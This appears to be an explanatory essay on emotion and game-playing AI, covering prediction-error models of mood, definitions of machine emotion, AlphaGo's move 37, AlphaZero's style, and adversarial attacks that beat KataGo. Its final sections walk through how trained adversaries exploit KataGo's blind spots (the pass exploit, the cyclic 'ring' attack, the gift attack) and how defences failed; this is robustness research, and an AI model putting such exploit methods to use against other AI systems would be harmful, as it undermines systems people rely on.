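In people, prediction errors also affect reported feelings. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes experiments in which gamblers became happier when results were better than expected and less happy when they were worse. Raising their dopamine levels with a drug strengthened the effect. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) varied the size of the rewards separately from the chance of winning. Happiness depended on surprises about the chance of winning, which helped people learn the task, but not on surprises about the size of the reward, which didn't help.

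Researchers often model happiness during such games with an equation that *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* applies to people with depression. When the safe option pays nothing, it comes to

happiness = baseline + *a* × (fading sum of expected winnings) + *b* × (fading sum of prediction errors)

where *a* and *b* set how much each sum matters. "Fading" means that older events count for less. If each event keeps 70 per cent of its weight from one gamble to the next, a pleasant surprise of 5 counts as 3.5 after one more gamble and 2.45 after two. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) explains mood in a similar way, as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. Mood would then indicate whether things have been getting better or worse.

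If emotion is a prediction error and its after-effects, AlphaGo came closest to having one during training, which used prediction errors, and had none during its matches. Its weights were fixed by the time it played Lee Sedol, so a fall in its value estimate from 0.60 to 0.35 wouldn't have changed how it judged the next position. Kasparov, by contrast, was distracted by game 2 for the rest of his rematch with Deep Blue.

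### An affect signal for robots

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) proposes turning an agent's prediction errors into a signal that people could read as emotion. When a robot keeps failing, the person teaching it may think it isn't learning, even while its value estimates are improving. The signal, called "Insight", is meant to correct that impression. It is the average size of the last five prediction errors, whether positive or negative.

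Hilpert and colleagues tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 64 squares. The robot earned 0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Insight was highest early in training, before the robot's rewards had visibly improved. It then faded almost everywhere as the robot's estimates settled, but stayed high at the vases. They call this pattern "trauma-like", though they warn against taking the word literally.

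A simple explanation for the pattern is that the robot corrected only a tenth of each error and soon learned to avoid vases, so it never broke enough of them for the errors to fade. If nothing else changed, breaking the same vase three times would produce errors of 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

The signal is a limited measure of emotion because a sudden improvement and an equally sudden setback produce the same signal. It also has no effect on the robot, although the prediction errors behind it change what the robot learns. Hilpert and colleagues don't claim that prediction errors are equivalent to emotion, and they haven't yet tested whether the signal helps human teachers.

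### Defining emotion by what it does

Whether any of these quantities is an emotion depends on the definition. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that an emotional state is a way of thinking that switches some of the mind's resources on and others off, a definition that doesn't exclude machines.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a 2022 proposal for autonomous AI by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The proposed agent has a "cost module" that expresses its discomfort as a single number. A hard-wired part of the module measures immediate discomfort, such as damage, and LeCun compared it to the source of pain and hunger. Another part learns to predict future discomfort, and he compared it to the source of fear and elation. He concluded that agents of this kind would inevitably have the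 equivalent of emotions. AlphaGo's value network does almost the same job as the learned part, but it predicts wins instead of discomfort.

Even Deep Blue arguably had an emotion in the functional sense. Its engineers gave it a normal time limit for each move and a longer one, which they called "panic time", for situations such as a sharp fall in the score of its best move. The falling score was a judgement of the situation, and it changed how long the machine could spend choosing a move.

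If these mechanisms count as emotions, the programs had some emotion, and the games show only competence without *human* emotion. Accepting this does not much weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, which concerns human motives such as kindness, because a value function for chess doesn't supply any.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman also thinks machines could have emotions, but he objects to using the word so broadly. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), he points out that if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim that intelligence requires emotion is trivial, because nothing can choose between options without some way of preferring one. If the word means a state in which one process disrupts another, he thinks the claim is false, because such states often get in the way of sensible decisions.

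In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), Sloman and Monica Croucher traced emotions to motives that disturb processes produced by other motives. By Sloman's later account, they argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that could produce such disturbances. For example, a quick and fairly stupid alarm might have to interrupt slower thinking. Sloman complained that many readers concluded that intelligence requires emotions, when emotions might only be a side effect of mechanisms that intelligence requires.

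Sloman found a similar mistake in Damasio's reasoning from brain damage. An injury can impair both emotion and decision-making because they share a mechanism, even if neither depends on the other. By Sloman's standard, AlphaGo's value network is a way of forming preferences, not an emotion. Deep Blue's panic time is a little closer to an emotion, although it prolonged the machine's search rather than interrupting it.

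### A body with something to lose

Damasio's account of feeling requires much more than a value estimate. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) describe feelings as mental expressions of the state of life in a body. They start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions compatible with life. They write that most attempts to build intelligent machines treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. "Today's robots lack feelings," they say in a passage quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. They propose building robots from soft materials, with a need to preserve themselves, and expect such machines to have an equivalent of feeling.

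In a related view, the neuroscientist Anil Seth traces emotion to the brain's predictions about the body's internal state, which help keep the body alive.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a simple version of this idea in software. Their network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits it saw could raise or lower its learning rate. When the correct labels for the images changed over time, this network adapted better than one without the feature, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

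The experiment suggests that having something at stake can help a learner, but it raises a problem for the bodily definition. The network had no body, only a number that its inputs could raise or lower. If such a number is enough to meet the definition, programmers could add one to a chess engine. If it isn't, the experiment shows a benefit of vulnerability but provides no evidence about emotion.

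Deep Blue and AlphaZero fail the bodily test because they had nothing to keep alive and losing did them no harm. If emotion requires a body at risk, these systems played well without any emotion, which is the strongest version of the argument from Deep Blue. Damasio's definition therefore gives the most support to the claim that a machine can decide well without emotion, even though his patients are the best-known evidence that people need emotion to do so.

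### One part among several

A third possibility is that a value estimate covers only one part of emotion. Arbib and Fellous (2004) divide the functions of emotion into communicating with others and organising one's own behaviour. A value function helps organise behaviour but does not communicate with others.

In *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, Fellous (2004) thinks robots could have emotions in the way a patient can have an artificial heart. He sees emotion as a way of sending very simple messages with large effects. A scream conveys almost nothing about the danger, but it changes what everyone nearby does. A rush of adrenaline works similarly inside the body. Engineers can already build many of emotion's separate functions, such as signalling to people or moving resources to an urgent task. Fellous calls these "engineering hacks" as long as they are largely independent, and thinks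 an emotional system begins when they interact. By this standard, Deep Blue's panic time is a hack.

*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) gives more exact conditions for an emotion-like controller. It must have needs that create urgency, and a memory of past episodes tagged with how well or badly they went. The two must combine to favour a general response, such as approaching or fleeing, which the controller then turns into a particular action. A system without these features doesn't qualify, however complex it is. AlphaZero has no needs, and it doesn't consult memories of particular games when it plays.

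The answer may also differ between emotions. Vaidya thinks a machine with general intelligence could be angry but not enraged, because rage requires a conscious feeling. Guilt seems to need more than a prediction error about one's own rewards. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) compared several equations for people's happiness during social decisions, and one that took responsibility into account fitted their ratings better than the basic one.

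If emotion has several functions, the argument from Deep Blue has to address each one separately. The game programs show that a machine can judge its options and learn from surprises using numbers that probably nobody feels. They also won without lasting moods or guilt, so chess and Go don't require either. A machine might still need some equivalent of guilt to be a good business partner.

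## Move 37 and other moves that surprised experts

When Kasparov ruled out a computer champion in 1989, he thought no program would match certain human abilities, including imagination. The usual counterexample is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016.

The move was a *shoulder hit*, in which a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre of the board. This presses the opposing stone towards the edge. The opponent usually extends along the edge and gains territory there, while the attacker builds strength facing the centre.

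AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, against a stone on the fourth. By convention, this gave away too much territory for an uncertain advantage in the centre, because each stone the opponent added along the fourth line would enclose three more points beneath it. When a shoulder hit is played on the fourth line against a stone on the third, each added stone encloses only two.

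*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of the game. David Silver recalled that Go players are taught very young to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and that some of them thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, stopped, taken aback, and spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, one of the match commentators checked his screens for an error and said, "I think we're seeing an original move."

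Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019) reports that Lee walked out of the room. He took 15 minutes to reply, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, though another account gives 12. He lost the game. Google DeepMind's web page on AlphaGo quotes him as saying that he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

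Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Later analysis supports the move but does not fully support calling it decisive. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a stronger program released after the match, would have exchanged one more pair of moves before playing the same shoulder hit. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, ran the game through KataGo and found the largest swing towards AlphaGo at move 50. Lee, who had the white stones, played the even-numbered moves, so the swing probably reflects a mistake of his.

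### One chance in 10,000

Google announced after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, and gave the same odds for Lee's winning move in game 4. The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict the moves of strong players, so it is an estimate rather than a count of how often people have played such a move.

The network's estimate of the chance that a strong player would choose move 37 was about 1 in 10,000. About 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have played it about thirty times as often as that. The network had learned that people avoid moves like this one.

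The search then overrode the network, because it gives a bonus to rarely tried moves and so eventually tries even an improbable one. If all the moves look equally good, they get visits roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so a move with a probability of 0.30 gets about 3,000 visits before a one-in-10,000 move gets its first. That first visit comes after just under 10,000 simulations in total, and at AlphaGo's speed, that many would have taken less than a second. After that, the search kept returning to the move because the resulting positions looked good.

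Move 37 was probably not a fluke. Bailey asks whether it was partly luck, since AlphaGo used randomness at several points. A different training run might have produced a program that missed it. But KataGo, which was trained separately and also through self-play, favours the same shoulder hit.

### Moves that people reject too soon

Strong players dismiss many moves without examining them. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge. According to a Go saying, the fourth line brings influence and the third line territory, but on the second line "there is only defeat". The six stones made White stronger and gained AlphaGo only four points at the side. Most players, "unwilling to bear the ignominy", would have rejected the idea instantly. But the stones also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down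 White's position and gained a winning advantage.

A trained player's distaste for the second line works a lot like a somatic marker, in Damasio's sense. It comes from past losses, saves time, and is usually right, but here it would have led the player to reject a good plan.

AlphaGo's policy network had learned some of human players' preferences from their games. But given enough time, the search will still get to a move that the network gives a low probability, whereas a person who finds a move shameful may never consider it.

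AlphaGo's goal also differed from the one many players have in practice. It maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would prefer a line that wins by one point 90 per cent of the time to a line that wins by thirty points 80 per cent of the time. Cerioli and colleagues ran into a side effect of this when they compared programs from computer tournaments with professionals. They counted a move as an error if it cost at least three points compared with KataGo's choice:

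| | Tournament programs | Professionals since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over the whole game | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Errors while the game was still open | 2.1% | 4.4% |

"Open" means that KataGo had given both players at least a 10 per cent chance of winning up to that point. A program that was winning easily gave points away to keep the position simple, and a losing program played on with hopeless invasions where a person would have resigned. KataGo may slightly overrate programs built like itself, but the reversal is large. The habit of giving points away explains odd moves late in a won game better than it explains move 37, which AlphaGo played while the game was still open.

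### AlphaZero's sacrifices

AlphaZero surprised chess players in a similar way. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the chess writer Natasha Regan studied its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). They describe a program that readily gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, to make its other pieces more active or to shut in the enemy king. The benefit often took many moves to appear.

Before its famous pawn sacrifice in 1996, Deep Blue had calculated all the way to winning the pawn back. AlphaZero often gave up material without calculating how it would regain it. Its value network had learned from the results of games, so it could rate a position as winning even when AlphaZero had fewer pieces. A missing pawn affected AlphaZero's play only by changing this estimate, whereas a human player needs some nerve to make such a sacrifice, because being behind in material is uncomfortable and the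 attack may fail.

### How alien the play was

Hassabis said in 2017 that AlphaZero played in an "almost alien" way, unlike either a human or a program. Some moves do look alien. In a game AlphaGo played against itself, White's 20th move is so odd that Fan assures readers in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that it isn't a misprint.

But the programs also found much that people already knew. Go players have spent centuries refining *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver said that AlphaGo Zero discovered, through self-play alone, the joseki people play. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. In chess, AlphaZero independently found and often played each of the twelve most popular human openings.

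McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They chose concepts that programmers had already turned into numbers, such as king safety and mobility, many of them from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that matched the concept's score, then checked whether the sum also predicted the score in new positions. They repeated this for different layers and stages of training.

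The network represented many of the concepts, which emerged during training. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimates from the number of pieces of each kind, and the weights settled close to the values chess players normally give them. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between successive versions. Between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, AlphaZero learned roughly what material is worth. By 64,000 steps it was better at evaluating king safety, and by 128,000 it was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

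This method has two limits. Activity that predicts a concept might play no part in choosing moves, and researchers can only test for concepts they already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore started from AlphaZero's choices. They compared the line of play that its search preferred with a worse line that it rejected, and looked for a list of weights **v** such that

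**v** · **z**₊ ≥ **v** · **z**₋

where **z**₊ is the network's activity along the preferred line and **z**₋ its activity along the rejected one. Suppose **v** gives one unit of the network a weight of 1, another a weight of −0.5 and the rest zero. If the two units have activities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the preferred line and 0.5 and 0.6 on the rejected one, the sums are 0.7 and 0.2, and the condition holds. Weights that pass this test across many positions are a candidate for a concept, even if nobody has a name for it.

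Schut and colleagues kept the candidate concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. They then gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better than they had at first, though the study had no control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, most of AlphaZero's ideas seem unfamiliar rather than truly alien, since a few worked examples shouldn't have helped anyone with truly alien ideas.

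### What human players did next

Professionals began to copy AlphaGo almost at once. One of its opening ideas was to invade a corner early at the point three lines from each edge, which textbooks had long advised against. AlphaGo made the invasion work by omitting some of the usual follow-up moves, and by spring 2017 at least one professional had tried it in an official game. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that players felt freer because of AlphaGo and were all trying styles that nobody had used before.

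In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the players had improved. They used a superhuman program to simulate 58 billion game patterns and compare more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with the moves the program would have chosen. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same sequence, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

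A program did the grading, so a player could have raised the score by memorising what such programs recommend. The burst of variety may also have been temporary. Cerioli and colleagues cite later research in which players who used AI converged on fewer patterns, and professional openings settled down after a few years of rapid change.

In their own October 2026 study, they looked at how complicated a position professionals are willing to tolerate. They treated the groups of stones and the contested areas on the board as a network. To find the links, they added stones at random and used KataGo to see which groups and areas became safer or weaker together. They called the result "tension", which is high when a single move can affect several fights at once.

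In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to learning from AI. They argue that general improvement wouldn't explain it, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when the best programs still played at amateur level and professionals had little to learn from them, so AI probably strengthened a trend that something else had started.

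People also find such positions hard. While the outcome was still open, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but they erred about 5 to 10 per cent of the time between moves 80 and 150, and nearly 15 per cent of the time between moves 170 and 190. The tournament programs' error rate stayed low throughout. Fatigue and time pressure may have contributed to the professionals' errors, along with complexity.

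### Who called it creative

Mind Matters argues that AlphaGo showed no more creative insight in move 37 than in its most ordinary moves. That describes the mechanism fairly, since the same networks and search produced them all. But it supports the argument from Deep Blue. If AlphaGo did nothing special to find move 37, then a program can produce a move that one of the world's best players calls creative without a special faculty for creativity or a feeling of inspiration.

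The word "creative" came from people. In Google Arts & Culture's account, Hassabis points out that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move is creative only if it also works. The rules of Go determined whether move 37 worked, but its originality was relative to human play. AlphaGo had estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play the move, and it used that estimate only to decide where to search. It had no use for the move's novelty. Spectators found the move beautiful, and professionals worked out what else they could do with the idea.

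Their appreciation came too late to influence the move. Composers and novelists rely on that kind of judgement to decide what to keep as they work, whereas AlphaGo could rely on a value network that had learned from who won. Hassabis now sets a harder test for machine creativity: inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. A program couldn't judge a new game's elegance from a final score, so it would need another way, perhaps learning what people enjoy. Move 37 provides no evidence about whether a program could do that without something like taste.

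## How superhuman Go programs are beaten

Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match with AlphaGo on 13 March 2016, three days after move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large area in the centre of the board. On move 78 Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two of Black's, which threatened to break the area open. Gu Li, one of China's strongest professionals, said he hadn't foreseen it. AlphaGo's policy network had given the move the same low probability as move 37, so AlphaGo had probably searched little of what could follow it.

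Demis Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. The value network still put the program's chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and the estimate didn't fall sharply until move 87. Hassabis had written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he only meant the output of the value network.

AlphaGo then played a string of poor moves, including threats that any strong player would answer. A simpler explanation for this apparent panic is that AlphaGo, which ignored the margin, played whatever seemed most likely to win. For example, a sound move might have a 5 per cent chance of winning and otherwise lose by two points, while a crude threat would lose by ten points if the opponent answered it. If the search gives the opponent some chance of overlooking the threat, it might estimate the threat's chance of winning at 8 per cent, and the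 program would play it. Each threat that Lee answered left AlphaGo worse off, and it resigned after move 180.

Later analysis found replies to move 78 that would have kept AlphaGo ahead, so the program lost because it misjudged a complicated position, not because Lee's move guaranteed a win. A single game couldn't show whether this was a rare mistake or a weakness that an opponent could exploit repeatedly.

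### Training a program to beat one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for an adversarial exploit, a strategy that beats a strong program by leading it into situations it misjudges. They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did.

Researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When its tree search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's own network to predict the move. The researchers could query that network on any position, but the adversary had no access to its weights.

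The adversary started from random play, so it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more before each move.

The first exploit the adversary found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed as if the game were over, the adversary passed too, and under the scoring rules in use KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. With this exploit, the adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search.

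A human player in KataGo's position might well have passed, expecting both sides to agree that the scattered stones were dead. But Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for playing by human conventions, and its training had included the rules it lost under. They then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they repeated the adversary's training and got a different exploit.

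### The ring of stones

A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one neighbouring point is empty. If the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off. The new exploit, called the cyclic attack, uses this rule on a group that loops round and joins up with itself:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in one part of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
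3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last empty neighbouring points and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began to set up the ring on move 20 and to surround it on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that, in the researchers' view, even a player with a few months' experience might have found.

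KataGo's search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulations it runs before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, yet the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which would take a good home computer over an hour a move, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

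For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed above 99 per cent. It then collapsed, often one move before the capture. That was too late, because in a sample of 25 lost games KataGo's last chance to save itself came about six moves before the ring could be captured. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling at a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

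The adversary was otherwise a terrible Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat any professional, so even at the top, no single ranking of playing strength predicts who will beat whom.

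People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs.

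### Three attempts at a defence

The cyclic attack looks easy to defend against because a person can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. All the defended programs were superhuman, or close to it, at the settings in the table.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
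|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer network | Cyclic attack | – | – | 78% |

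**Hand-made positions.** KataGo's developer, David Wu, began this defence in December 2022. He chose positions from the adversary's games, added variations by hand, and had KataGo start a small share of its self-play games from them, at first about one in 1,250. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it learned to build rings of other shapes and began winning again.

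The gift attack is another new exploit. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange, because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. More search protects KataGo better from this attack than from rings. Pelrine made the gift attack work when KataGo didn't search, but failed when it used 256 and 512 visits.

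In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. By the end it could beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the one from the last round. A newly trained adversary also beat it at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent as much computing, but hardly ever won at 4,096. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the network it started from won 66 per cent of their games at 4,096 visits.

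KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, still won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of the defended programs to beat with a ring.

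The transformer even misjudged a ring on a small 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the network and its search put White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent.

### Why self-play is the main suspect

Several Go programs by different developers share the weakness, so its cause is probably something they have in common. The transformer experiment makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause.

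In self-play, a program plays only opponents that share its mistakes. If its value network wrongly rates large rings of stones as safe, the program won't protect its own rings, and it won't try to surround its opponent's because the network predicts that the attack will fail. Since neither side exploits the error and rings are rare in normal play, the game results contain almost nothing that would correct it. In a human club, players have different habits, and one of them would eventually try surrounding a ring.

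In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Programs trained in practice have no such guarantee. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a learner can cycle, beating its latest version while becoming vulnerable to an older one. KataGo's losses to a beginner-level program are evidence against some researchers' expectation that this problem would fade in Go as players got stronger.

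Self-play can't be the whole explanation. It explains why KataGo's training lacked examples of these rings, but KataGo later got examples from Wu and again in the nine rounds. Both times it learned to handle the rings it trained on but failed on slightly different ones, even though the differences hardly matter to a person. Something about how these networks learn seems to keep them from picking up the general idea of a ring. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the cause is AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more broadly.

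Other training methods might do better. Some programs for other games have trained against a varied population of opponents, which should make a shared blind spot less likely to persist. Tseng and colleagues also suggest finding ways to train attackers with less computing, because attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending in their nine rounds.

### Shin Jinseo's win in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a series in Seoul on terms that heavily favoured him. He took Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo moved, a lead of about 17 points according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020,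 according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news brief. That hardware would still have allowed far more than the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues rated recent KataGo networks as superhuman.

The Go teacher Efimenko (2026) explains in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* that the organisers meant the handicap and the extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. If they succeeded, Shin had about a 50 per cent chance of winning the series. The Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put his chance of winning at 99 per cent at the start of the last game, but such figures normally come from Go programs and assume that both sides will play like a program. Shin had lost the first game with the same two-stone start. The Korean reporter 강 (2026) wrote in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* that an unexpected early move caught him out and KataGo crushed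 him.

Shin won the second game by 4½ points and the third by 11½. In the second he chose the "flying dagger", a long and difficult corner sequence that fills much of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback. This was the closest he came to using a known weakness. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the sequence, and a professional had used it to beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer, but KataGo's developer had long since added it to the training. 羊城晚报 says he chose it to protect his lead, and Shin said afterwards that his plan for the opening had worked. In the third game he avoided fighting and played for territory. The Korean newspaper 서울신문 credited the win to that strategy in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

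There is no sign that he used the cyclic attack. DoNews reports that he captured a large white group in the second game, but neither it nor the fuller accounts describe a ring, and quiet territorial play is nearly the opposite of the attack. His win shows that KataGo is ahead by roughly two stones and a lot of thinking time. Pelrine's wins don't measure that lead, because he gave KataGo nine stones and still beat it.

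After the second game, Shin said that the pressure had mounted midway through and that he had briefly believed he was losing, but that he calmed himself down and found the right move. He seems to have had to manage his emotion, though it may also have helped him notice that the position needed care. He didn't distinguish between these two effects in his account.

### Would unease have saved the program?

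KataGo put its chance of winning above 99 per cent while its largest group was dying, in a kind of position it had rarely encountered in training. A person might have felt uneasy and looked again. KataGo may have lost because it had no equivalent of that unease. If so, these games show a disadvantage of playing without emotion.

One observation by Wang and colleagues supports it. During training, the adversary went through a phase in which it attacked large groups that were often not rings. This worked well against strong versions of KataGo playing without search, but less and less well against an early, weak version. The weak version apparently played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, many of them unnecessary. Some happened to save the group, though the program didn't seem to detect the trap. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who defend at random because they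 can't tell when they need to.

So caution can protect a player who doesn't understand the danger. The protection wasn't reliable, since the adversary still won some games against the weak version, and that version was cautious despite having no more feeling than its successors. Tseng and colleagues point out that this kind of safety is also unstable in people. A beginner who wastes moves capturing stones that are already dead will stop after learning that they are dead, and will lose the accidental protection.

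The hypothesis also needs a trigger for the alarm. Deep Blue's "panic time" began when its score fell, but KataGo's estimate didn't fall until it was too late to save the ring. In Damasio's theory, a somatic marker comes from earlier bad outcomes, and KataGo had rarely lost a ring in training, so it would have had little to learn one from. The alarm would therefore have to respond to how unfamiliar the position was. Never Give Up, the program that explored Atari games, measured how unfamiliar a screen was, and a Go program could perhaps do something similar.

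An alarm would help KataGo only if it triggered a useful response. The obvious response is to search for longer, and this sometimes works. Wang and colleagues took ten losing positions from games against an older version of the adversary and gave KataGo 500,000 visits instead of 1,600. It found a winning move in eight of them. But when they took five positions that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion, it chose a losing move every time, so an alarm that only made it search for longer would not have helped in those positions.

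Amateurs avoid the trap by seeing that the ring is in danger and capturing the small group inside it before the ring falls. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can make the right decision against their attacks virtually 100 per cent of the time. KataGo lacks the amateur's understanding of the shape. Without that understanding, a player who felt uneasy might not even know which part of the board to worry about.

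A well-calibrated estimate of its chance of winning might serve the same purpose for a program as unease. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, the program wins 70 per cent of the games in which it estimates a 70 per cent chance. In 250 games against the adversary that exploited passing, KataGo always estimated its chance at more than 99.5 per cent after its last move, but it won only three games, or 1.2 per cent. The adversary's network estimated its own chance at 98.6 per cent, and it won 98.8 per cent. A network can therefore make accurate estimates in such positions if it has trained on them. It is harder to get a program to signal low confidence in positions it *hasn't* trained on, and neither team tested such a signal.

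These defeats are also weaker evidence of human superiority than they seem. Professionals had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the adversary found it. One reason may be that players trust the program. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program ignores a group that looks unsafe, human opponents tend to assume it has a reply ready. Kasparov made a similar assumption when he resigned a game against Deep Blue that he might have drawn. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for the equivalent of 2,200 days on a graphics processor. Nobody can do that with a human champion, but if someone could, they would probably find exploits there too.

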